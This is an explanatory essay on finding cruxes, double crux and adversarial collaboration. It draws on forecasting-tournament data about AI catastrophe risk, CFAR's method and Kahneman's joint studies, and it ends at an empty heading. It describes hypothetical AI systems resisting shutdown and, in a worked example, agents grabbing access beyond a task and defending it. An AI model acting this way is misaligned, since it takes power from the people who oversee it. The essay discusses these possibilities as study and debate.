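# Finding cruxes and adversarial collaboration in disagreements over AI risk

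## The dispute over AI risk and what a crux is

A crux is a claim on which someone's opinion depends, so if they changed their mind about the claim, they would also change their mind about the matter in dispute. Researchers have looked for cruxes in the dispute over how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Two methods may help. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim that is a crux for both of them. In adversarial collaboration, opponents run a joint project under rules they agree on beforehand.

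The people who worry most about AI expect systems that surpass human abilities, possibly quite suddenly. They doubt that developers will solve the problem of alignment, which means giving such systems goals compatible with human ones. They expect people to hand over control anyway because it will be much more efficient. A system with the wrong goals might act to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that humans need to live. Those who worry less reply that progress may stall and that regulators will intervene. They add that killing everyone would be logistically hard, since millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach.

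Both camps state their views as probabilities. A 3% chance of human extinction by 2100 is a degree of belief, since there are no past centuries with advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. It means the forecaster thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing one of three marked balls from an urn of a hundred. Giving a number at least shows who disagrees with whom, since "the risk is high" might mean 2% to one speaker and 40% to another. Published estimates vary widely. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of a large forecasting tournament with its organisers, lists estimates from 0.0005% for extinction by 2120 to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe by the same year, though the definitions behind them differ.

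People may not hold such numbers firmly. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger described a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. Karger's team then showed the same people the true probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. The second answer is not obviously better than the first, because some respondents in follow-up work picked the lowest figure available. At the time of the interview, the team had not tried this on specialists. Some of the difference between estimates of 0.4% and 3% may reflect how people handle small numbers rather than what they think about AI.

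### The tournament of 2022

Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock run the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, and brought together two groups of people with different reasons to be believed.

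Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts of world events. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions set by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project gave the title each year to the best 2% of its volunteers. They earned it by forecasting elections, prices and protests months or a year or two ahead. Nobody has shown that this skill extends to events eighty years away.

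The experts worked at universities, companies and think tanks on AI, nuclear war, biological risk, climate change or existential risk in general. FRI invited some directly and reached others through its professional networks. Self-selection may have skewed both groups. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. In all, 169 people made forecasts, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own table counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

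The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, where the two groups argued and revised again. Finally, each team reviewed other teams' conclusions and could update once more. At every stage participants wrote out their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

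Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For short-run questions, FRI set money aside to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. Paying for accuracy does not work for the year 2100, so the long-run questions used a technique called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own view unpaid and then, for a reward, predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger's team found that people who had to predict superforecasters' answers forecast about as accurately as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The questions in that experiment were resolved soon afterward, so it offers only indirect support for using the method on long-run questions.

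The organisers defined two outcomes. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median probabilities that AI would cause each, among superforecasters and AI experts, were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
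| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert rows are based on forecasts from about thirty AI experts. "Catastrophe" here is much milder than the "existential catastrophe" of FRI's later work. In the 2023 exercise described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. The two projects' forecasts are therefore not directly comparable, since a plague that killed a billion people in a year and left the rest to rebuild would count as a catastrophe under the 2022 definition but not as an existential catastrophe under the 2023 one.

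Four months of argument changed little. The AI experts' median forecast of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, or from twelvefold to eightfold as a ratio. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. Karger allows that news of growing attention to AI safety may have moved the experts, rather than their opponents' arguments. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side had materially moved the other.

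The two groups disagreed much more on some questions than on others. Both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, for which a geological record exists, at about 0.004%. They were also fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive, with a median year of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. But they disagreed sharply about its effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked where an extra $10,000 or a hundred new researchers should go.

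### Why the two sides stayed apart

Critics offered two explanations, one about each group. The first was that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case they were rejecting. Scott Alexander (2023) wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb those arguments.

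Alexander quotes the recollections of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He also admitted that he had no ready answer for people who dismissed AI, because he had spent so long among those who took it seriously that he had half forgotten that intelligent people could regard it as hype. If the experts could not make the case for concern, the superforecasters' failure to change their minds is little evidence against it.

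McCluskey also blamed the format. The organisers had spread participants' efforts to persuade each other over 59 questions, and he would have dropped most of them to concentrate on a few core cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. His one clear success came from focusing on a crux. A fellow participant thought that how an AI could ever understand causality was a deep mystery. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had similar objections he never got round to describing.

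Both criticisms imply that the sides should move closer together if given more time, better advocates and a narrower subject. The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, also offer a less hopeful explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when the danger of being proved wrong was further off. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Hadshar's figures loosely fit this explanation. Among the fifth of experts who best predicted other people's answers, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, against 3% for all the AI experts. But that fifth was only five people, and their skill at guessing superforecasters' opinions does not show that their own forecasts for 2100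 are accurate.

In April and May 2023, before McCluskey and Alexander published these criticisms in July, FRI ran a second, much smaller exercise to find out what drives disagreement about long-run AI risk. It covered only AI, and its main task was to search for cruxes, so its results bear on both criticisms.

### What makes a claim a crux

Suppose two sisters, Ana and Bea, are considering a house by a river. Ana wants to buy it and Bea does not. Bea believes that the cellar floods most winters, and Ana believes that it stays dry. The flooding is a crux for each of them, because Bea would agree to buy the house if she learned that the cellar stays dry, and Ana would decide against it if she learned that the cellar floods. The kitchen also matters to them, but it is not a crux. Both sisters dislike it, and Ana would be a little less keen on the house if she knew what a new kitchen costs, but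 nothing they could learn about it would change either sister's decision.

A forecast has no yes or no to reverse, so with probabilities the definition becomes a matter of degree. Write *U* for the ultimate question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and *C* for some question that will have an answer sooner. A forecaster gives a probability for *C*, and then two conditional forecasts: the probability of *U* if *C* turns out true, and the probability of *U* if it turns out false. For someone whose beliefs are consistent, these fit together as

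P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Suppose a forecaster puts *U* at 10%. She thinks *C* is a coin toss, and would move to 18% if it came out true and 2% if false. *C* is a strong crux for her because she will move eight points either way. A second question, also a coin toss, would move her only to 10.5% or 9.5%, so it matters but isn't a crux. A third would move her to 90%, but she gives that outcome one chance in a thousand, and otherwise she will stay at about 9.9%. On average, the third question would move her by less than a fifth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues keep the word crux for questions with a large *expected* effect, which is the size of each change weighted by its likelihood. They call the third question a red flag, though some people would call it a crux because the possible change is so large.

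In the equation, her forecast today is the weighted average of the two forecasts she might hold later. She can therefore expect a crux to change her forecast, but not to raise or lower it on average. Whether she moves towards a particular opponent also depends on the opponent's numbers.

People ask three different things of a crux, and it can deliver one without the others. It might locate a disagreement, by showing where two lines of reasoning part. The way to check is to have both sides suppose the same answer and see whether the gap closes. FRI did something close to this in a survey after the tournament, asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and on the assumption they put human extinction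 by that date at 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6%. So the arrival of such AI weighed heavily with both groups, but supposing it left them sixfold apart where they had been ninefold apart, and in percentage points the gap grew. Most of their disagreement must lie in what they expect to happen once the technology exists. (The survey worded extinction slightly differently from the tournament, and only 23 experts answered the conditional question, so the exact ratios deserve little trust.)

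A crux might also be a question whose answer would bring the two sides closer together, judging by how each side now says it would respond to each possible answer. The tournament's short-run questions were unlikely to do this. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts for the next few years hardly differed. The outcomes were therefore unlikely to show that one side was much more accurate than the other. After the first 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

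A crux might instead produce agreement now, because discussing it changes somebody's mind before any new facts arrive, as discussing causality did for McCluskey's teammate. Ana and Bea could find out in ten minutes that they differ over the cellar and agree that the coming winter will settle it, but still want different things that evening.

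## Double crux: how two people look for a claim both opinions turn on

Ana and Bea found their double crux, the cellar, without trying. The double crux method is for people who don't know where to look for one. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which was founded in 2012 and runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, described the method in a 2016 essay and warned that he and his colleagues were still changing how they practised it.

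In double crux, each person says what would change their own mind. To do this, both have to accept that they might be wrong, assume that the other has reasons, and believe that the question has an answer. In an ordinary argument, each person guesses the reasons for the other's opinion and attacks those, while hiding the weak points in their own. Sabien thinks this wastes effort, because people know their own reasons far better than their opponents do. Someone can spend ten minutes proving a point that could never have changed the listener's mind. CFAR distinguishes a strong version of double crux, in which both people have agreed to use the method, from a weak version, in which only one of them knows it and tries to draw out the other's reasons. The weak version is harder, because an angry opponent may take a request to discuss underlying reasons as a trap.

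### The logical form

A claim B is a double crux for a disputed claim A if the two people also disagree about B, the one who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the one who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true. In Sabien's example, A is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The last two conditions give the conditionals "if not B, then not A" and "if B, then A".

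Sabien counts finding B as a victory even if nobody yet knows whether B is true. The two people still disagree about uniforms, but they now agree on what the answer depends on and can look for evidence instead of repeating their conclusions. Sabien likewise writes in *Double Crux*, his chapter of CFAR's later handbook, that the pair have won when they accept the same if-then statements. Ideally, B is also more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, they look for a further claim C that B depends on, and so on.

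The definition does not quite guarantee that much agreement. The believer has only said "if not B, then not A", and the doubter has only said "if B, then A". In *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, Eli Tyre, who has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, calls a crux that works in only one direction monodirectional. For example, a business owner will drop a project if she learns that it would bankrupt the company, but learning that it wouldn't doesn't oblige her to go ahead. One conditional each is still enough for two people to end up agreeing about A. If B proves true, the doubter changes their mind and the believer doesn't, and if B proves false, the reverse happens. They may not, however, reach the shared picture of the world that Sabien hopes for.

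### The steps

The two people start with a disagreement, which can be yes against no or a difference of degree, such as 60% against 90%. They then make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. For example, it is easier to settle whether someone should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday than whether he should be more outgoing. Some disagreements end here because they were only about words, and CFAR regards that as a success.

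Next, each person looks for their own cruxes, preferably before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. They can also search together, each saying what would change their mind. People who can't explain why they hold an opinion may do better to describe what they expect to happen if they get their way.

Once they have a candidate, each of them imagines learning that they were wrong about it and checks whether they would change their mind about A. CFAR calls this step "resonating". It catches claims that sound right until someone takes them seriously. Sabien imagines hearing himself say that uniforms would cut bullying by half, then retreating to the weaker claim that they might reduce open bullying. If the candidate passes this check, the pair repeat the process on B until they reach something they can look up or test.

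### A worked example

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that advanced AI systems will pursue power, and Omar thinks there is a 30% chance. "Pursue power" could mean anything from trying to take over the world to collecting more passwords than a job requires, so they first agree on a wording. Their agreed claim, A, is that by 2040, in at least one long task in a hundred, the leading AI agents will obtain money, access or computing capacity that the task does not need, and will try to keep it when someone tries to take it away.

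Each then lists their reasons. Ruth writes that extra access helps with almost any task, so training that rewards success will also reward getting extra access. She adds that developers can train agents out of the habit in the situations they test, but that this training won't carry over to new situations, and that competition leaves firms little time to look for the problem. Omar writes that human overseers will notice the habit, that developers will train it out as they have trained out other faults, and that customers won't buy agents that take things without permission.

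Both lists mention training, so their candidate for B is that training against the habit will fail in situations it did not cover. Ruth imagines learning that such training works everywhere, but she would still worry because firms might skip it if it cost too much. They change B to the claim that no training firms can afford will remove the habit in situations the training did not cover. Now Ruth would give up A if B were false. Omar then imagines that B is true. He first thinks that customers would refuse such agents, but he expects them to buy agents of some kind, and no firm would have a better one to sell, so he would accept A.

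In numbers, say both would put A at 90% if B were true and at 10% if it were false. Ruth thinks B is 75% likely, and Omar thinks it is 25% likely. Their opinions about A follow:

Ruth: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

Omar: 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

The whole forty-point gap comes from B. If they learned whether B is true, they would both move to 90% or both move to 10%.

They can't test B yet, because it is about agents that nobody has built. So they look for a related claim they can test now, and design an experiment. They would train present-day agents in simulated offices until the agents stopped taking permissions they did not need, then set them to work in a simulated hospital unlike anything in their training and count how often the habit came back. Ruth says she will largely give up B if it stays away, and Omar says he will largely accept B if it returns at half its old rate or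 more. Neither has changed their mind yet, but both think the experiment is worth running.

The plan could still fail. After seeing the result, the person it counts against may decide that today's agents are a poor guide to those of 2040. Imagining the result beforehand should bring out that objection, but people don't always predict their own reactions well. Sabien accepts that someone may check B and find their belief in A unchanged, and he counts even that as progress over agreeing to disagree.

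Now suppose Ruth has the same conversation with Lena, who rejects A for a different reason. Lena thinks that agents will have no aims that outlast a task, and that without such aims they would have no reason to hold on to anything. She would accept A if she learned that agents do develop lasting aims. Whether training carries over to new situations makes no difference to her. Lasting aims make no difference to Ruth, who thinks an agent could grab access and defend it in the course of a single long job. Each of them has a crux, but they have no double crux. If they settled both questions anyway, there would be four possible results:

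| Does the training carry over? | Do agents develop lasting aims? | Ruth on A | Lena on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Believes | Believes |
| Yes | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| No | No | Believes | Rejects |
| Yes | Yes | Rejects | Believes |

In the third case they still hold their original opinions, and in the fourth they have swapped them. They would do better to ask why lasting aims matter to one of them and not to the other. Their underlying disagreement may be about whether an agent needs such aims to resist losing access.

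Mismatches of this kind are likely in arguments about AI risk, because the case for concern often has several steps, from superhuman ability to failed alignment to the handing over of control. Someone who believes all three steps has three cruxes, since the case fails if any step is wrong. A sceptic who doubts all three would change her mind only if she were persuaded of every one. Tyre calls this a conjunctive crux. His example is a man who would pay to have his body frozen after death only if it cost about $50 a month and he also wanted to be identified with the sort of people involved. If the sceptic doubts just one step, that step is a double crux, but if she doubts all three, the only crux she shares with the believer is the whole case, which is what they disagreed about in the first place. Tyre finds that cruxes with two parts are common and cruxes with three less so. When someone lists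 many more, he suspects that a deeper assumption lies behind them and advises looking for it.

### The case against double crux

Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *Contra double crux* that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. He thinks an opinion on a hard question usually rests on many considerations of middling weight, so a person can give up one and barely change their mind. Two people may agree that a piece of evidence matters and which side it supports, and differ only over how much it should count. Lewis grants that double crux conversations can go well, but he credits the curiosity and goodwill that the method requires at the start. He thinks people who already have these qualities would do better to argue as good philosophers do.

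In the discussion that followed, Lewis derived a test from the definition. If B is strictly a crux for A, then A is false whenever B is false, so nobody can consistently think A more likely than B. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad. She names as her crux that it would cause a recession, which she thinks is 60% likely. If that is strictly her crux, the tax rise is bad only if it causes a recession, so she can be at most 60% sure that it's bad. Lewis predicted that people who believed they had found cruxes would break this rule at least a quarter of the time, and he offered to bet on it.

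A CFAR staff member called Dan replied that being a crux is a matter of degree. The woman may think the tax rise 98% likely to be bad if it causes a recession and 78% likely to be bad if it doesn't, which averages to the 90% she started with. Her numbers are consistent, and the recession matters to her, but she would think the tax rise probably bad either way. Lewis answered this kind of loosening by arguing that "strong consideration" already describes such a claim, in words everyone knows. Dan conceded that telling people to look for the considerations to which their beliefs are most sensitive would be a decent substitute, but he still preferred a short word that was easy to learn and use. He also thought the main benefit of looking for your own cruxes was that you try to change your own mind, which you understand better than your opponent's.

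The dispute over the word matters little, because the Forecasting Research Institute already sides with Dan in defining it by expected change, and forecasters can measure a consideration without deciding what to call it. Lewis's more serious complaint is about people who discover that a big, controversial opinion of theirs depends on a single claim. He says they should be alarmed, because they have probably given that claim too much weight, and should check with people who know the field. Double crux encourages them to welcome the discovery and concentrate on that claim.

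### What the teachers replied

Tyre agreed with much of the criticism. He said that double crux is hard to use, and that most of the complete resolutions he could remember had been between CFAR staff. He also said that people often fail to find a double crux but can still make progress by working on a claim that is a crux for only one of them. But he thought cruxes were more common than Lewis supposed, especially when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do.

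Tyre argued mainly that many considerations can depend on one assumption. For example, someone may have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them would become irrelevant if she learned that she was on the moon. Tyre thinks stubborn disagreements often depend on an assumption in this way, and that people miss it because each takes their own background assumption for granted. In one real conversation about open borders, one person turned out to expect open borders to bring hardly any more immigration than existing US policy. The pair settled that point with available statistics and a rough calculation. Tyre's argument shows that people with many reasons for a view can still have a crux, but not how often they do.

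Sabien thought that one reason often far outweighs the others, and that most people add the others afterwards as justification instead of carefully weighing many pieces of evidence. He told Lewis that he would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, lean towards dropping it at 10% to 25%, and be confused if the figure were below 10%.

In a later discussion, a defender of the method estimated that people have a single dominant crux for a belief about a third of the time. If that holds independently for two people, both will have one in about a ninth of their disagreements, and a double crux also requires the two to match. The defender agreed that double cruxes turn up about 5% of the time. These are impressions, not measurements, but 5% is well below the level at which Sabien had said he would lean towards giving up. The defender also said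 that CFAR had by then moved towards the "spirit of double crux", which meant people looking for their own cruxes and making claims easier to check, whether or not the two sides' cruxes matched.

### Working forward, and other variants

Some people prefer to argue forward from premises that both sides share. One person lays out an argument a step at a time, and the other stops them at the first step they reject. The pair then repeat the process for that step. Ruth would begin with the premise that extra access helps with almost any task, then argue that training rewards gaining access, that agents therefore acquire the habit, and that developers cannot remove that habit.

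A former workshop participant who compared the approaches warned that, with the forward method, the pair may dig into an early step that has nothing to do with why the listener disagrees. Omar might quibble with Ruth's first premise for an hour when his real objection is to her last. Double crux works backwards through the argument. Ruth would first ask whether Omar would accept A if he believed that developers could not remove the habit, and would go back to an earlier step only if he said yes. The former participant still saw a need for the forward method, because people usually have to explain their positions before anyone can tell where the cruxes might be.

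Other variants divide the work. One person can propose cruxes while the other only asks questions and says whether they share each one, and then they switch roles. CFAR suggests that in a group of three, whoever is talking least should work out how the other two are misunderstanding each other and translate between them.

In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre himself does not endorse following the published steps in order. He recommends writing down the chain of cruxes and often paraphrasing the other person. According to *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, his training sessions consist mostly of exercises in such habits. A person can also use part of the method alone. For everyday decisions, *Finding Cruxes* recommends taking a minute to ask what would change the decision before spending an hour on something, then turning the answer into a prediction that events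 can prove wrong.

### Evidence that it works

Most of the evidence comes from the impressions of people who teach the method. Sabien said in 2017 that CFAR had taught it to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short courses at conferences. He believed that more people found it useful than struggled with it. Tyre thought that people who attended his full-day sessions became much better at it. He based this partly on how many conversations they had successfully resolved, but did not give the number.

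Dan supplied figures from CFAR's workshops, where participants paired off, chose a disagreement and tried the method for about twenty minutes, with staff on hand to help. Of 124 people who filled in a form afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. Those who had found one rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, against 7.56 for everyone else. People who had easily found an interesting disagreement gave an average of 8.14, and people who had found that difficult gave 7.08, a gap about twice as large. The form had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind, and no group had an ordinary conversation for comparison.

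The figure of 49% in twenty minutes is also hard to reconcile with a later estimate of 5%. Participants were probably applying a looser standard, and some may have persuaded themselves. A critic suggested that an eager pupil might invent a crux to make a technique taught by someone she admires seem to work. The defender who had given the one-in-three estimate found this plausible, but said he had tried to allow for it. Lewis compared the testimonials to those for complementary medicine, which has many satisfied customers but does badly in proper trials. Workshop participants may have paid thousands of dollars, enjoyed the company and benefited from other lessons, and would then have praised double crux whether or not it worked.

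People who tried the method without CFAR's staff had mixed results. In a comment on the copy of *Double Crux* posted to the discussion site LessWrong, a member of a Chicago group reported "moderate success". On the group's first attempt, pairs worked at blackboards for about fifteen minutes, after which most conversations went off track. The former participant who compared the forward and backward approaches had also taught the method to friends at a three-day event, and did not think any of them had started using it.

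The nearest thing to an experiment on double crux took place at a single CFAR workshop. Tyre and a colleague, Lauren Lee, taught the method to half the participants, while Sabien talked with the other half about what makes conversations go well or badly. Sabien reported that the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But he gave no figures, and the people judging the outcome had an interest in it. He also saw a flaw in the comparison, because nobody had told the other group to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. That instruction alone might explain the difference, and people can follow it without looking for cruxes. Sabien acknowledges in the handbook that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and there appears to be no published controlled test of it.

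## Adversarial collaboration: opponents agree on the test before seeing the result

Ruth and Omar finished by designing an experiment and saying beforehand how each result would affect their opinions. Rival scientists have done much the same in adversarial collaborations since at least the 1980s. They plan a study together, agree on which results would support each side, and publish the findings jointly, often with a neutral colleague arbitrating.

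The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In his late-career lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traced the idea to experiments he had run about forty years earlier with his wife, Anne Treisman. They had found an effect in how people see moving objects but disagreed about the role of attention in it. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a good reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory. Neither changed their mind, and they took another eight years to publish.

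Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ. People normally reason forward, from a theory to what it implies. If an opponent proposes a good test, they can't see how their theory would allow the result the opponent predicts, so they agree that it would count against them. Once they know the result, they can reason backward from it and much more easily find a small change to the theory that would accommodate it. They then break the agreement in good faith, believing that their only mistake was to accept the test.

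Kahneman still preferred joint work to the usual exchange of critiques and replies, in which each side attacks the other's weakest argument and hardly anyone concedes a point. He had claimed that people regret things they did more than things they failed to do. When Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec published findings that seemed to contradict this, showing that old people mostly regret what they never did, he proposed a joint experiment. He argued that such regret is wistful, not intense. The experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so both sides had been partly wrong.

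Kahneman then wrote a protocol for such projects, and in 2001 he and two colleagues presented the method as new. Edwin Locke wrote to tell them that he had published a similar project in 1988 with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people should take part in setting their own goals. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman apologised to all three in *Erratum* (2001).

### The rules

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presents the protocol as eight suggestions. The first is that a researcher tempted to write a critique of someone's work should consider inviting that person to do joint research instead, so the opponent actually holds the disputed view. If the two are far apart, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.

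Opponents also have to agree on what they disagree about. Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist who runs such projects, advises participants in slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022) to keep working on their definitions of the competing views until everyone accepts them. Each side then has to describe the other's position in terms the other recognises, so it can't test a caricature.

Next they plan a first study. Each participant tries to identify results that would change their mind at least a little, and says how they would interpret results that went against their theory. The arbiter writes this down, because people later misremember what they said. Clark adds that they should preregister the plan by publicly filing the methods and analyses before collecting data.

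The participants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another. The rule allows for Kahneman's observation that people seem to gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain away a result they dislike. They will think of an objection, and the extra study turns it into a prediction that can be tested and may prove wrong.

The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one participant if the other stops cooperating. Otherwise everyone signs a single article. If the participants still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter holds them to a length agreed beforehand. Mellers and colleagues also recommend strict deadlines because delays cause conflict.

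### Linda the bank teller

The rules grew out of a dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Years before, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described to study participants a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

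Hertwig suspected that people might take "bank tellers and active feminists" to include every woman who is either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" means both groups. He asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description, giving different students different descriptions so that nobody could spot a contradiction. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

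For the joint study Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought people would not misread. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that people would still make the error. Hertwig predicted that they would not. They agreed that each could propose one further experiment after the first, and Mellers collected the data from American students. The students' average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda, were:

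| Other items each student judged | Bank tellers | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, with about 108 students in each group, Kahneman's prediction held for Linda. But the error did not appear in a matching story about James, a rebellious comic from a bohemian family, whom students had to imagine as an artist and a Republican. Hertwig thought the extra item, such as "high school teachers", had interfered with the estimates, so he proposed removing it. Without it, the error disappeared with the wording "and are" but remained with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman suspected students think more analytically about a description when they see it alone. He proposed giving them five other items to rank, and the error returned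 with both wordings, for James as well as Linda.

Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not judge by resemblance in some conditions. They also agreed that comparing items makes the error more likely, which neither had set out to test. But by their own account, they still disagreed when the project ended. Kahneman thought that two of the experiments had conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule out ambiguity as a cause when people compare items.

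Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, and found the error for Linda but not for James. According to FORRT's record of the replication, they found no support for Hertwig's explanation. Kahneman seems to have been largely right on the point that started the dispute, but the joint experiments had not convinced Hertwig.

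### Income and happiness

A later collaboration ended in much fuller agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked Americans yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported no plateau. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. In his data, average happiness rose by about the same amount each time income doubled, well beyond $200,000.

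Kahneman and Killingsworth asked Mellers to help them reconcile their findings. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) began by listing what they agreed on. Both studies had tried to measure the same thing and had produced valid results. Killingsworth had the better measure, so Kahneman accepted that average happiness kept rising with income. Killingsworth accepted that the plateau was real and should appear somewhere in his own data. They guessed that it would appear only among unhappy people and, after adjusting the old threshold for inflation, decided to look for it at about $100,000.

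They found the plateau among the least happy people. Within each income bracket, they ranked people by happiness, then compared each rank across brackets. At the 15th percentile, where 15% of the bracket were less happy, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. At the 30th percentile, it kept rising at nearly the same rate. At the 85th, it rose faster above $100,000 than below, which neither man had expected. These opposite changes had cancelled out in Killingsworth's averages.

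The joint article explains the mistake each side had made. The old survey's questions were too easy to answer positively. At high incomes people gave 89% of the possible positive answers, so the survey could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, then drawn a conclusion about everyone. Killingsworth had looked only at averages and hadn't checked whether the spread of happiness changed with income.

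This is the clearest of the three cases in which opponents changed their minds, but it was also the easiest. The data already existed, and each man could keep his main finding once they had narrowed Kahneman's. Killingsworth, rather than a neutral party, did the analysis. Deaton took no part, and the article carries a note that readers should not assume he endorses it. Killingsworth and colleagues admit that they were lucky to find such a close match.

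The two opponents' agreement also didn't settle whether money makes people happier, and outsiders could still dispute their shared interpretation. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that the study compared different people at different incomes. The least happy people earning $200,000 may not be the ones who would be least happy on $50,000, so the comparison can't show how a rise in income would affect a particular unhappy person.

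### Two theories of consciousness

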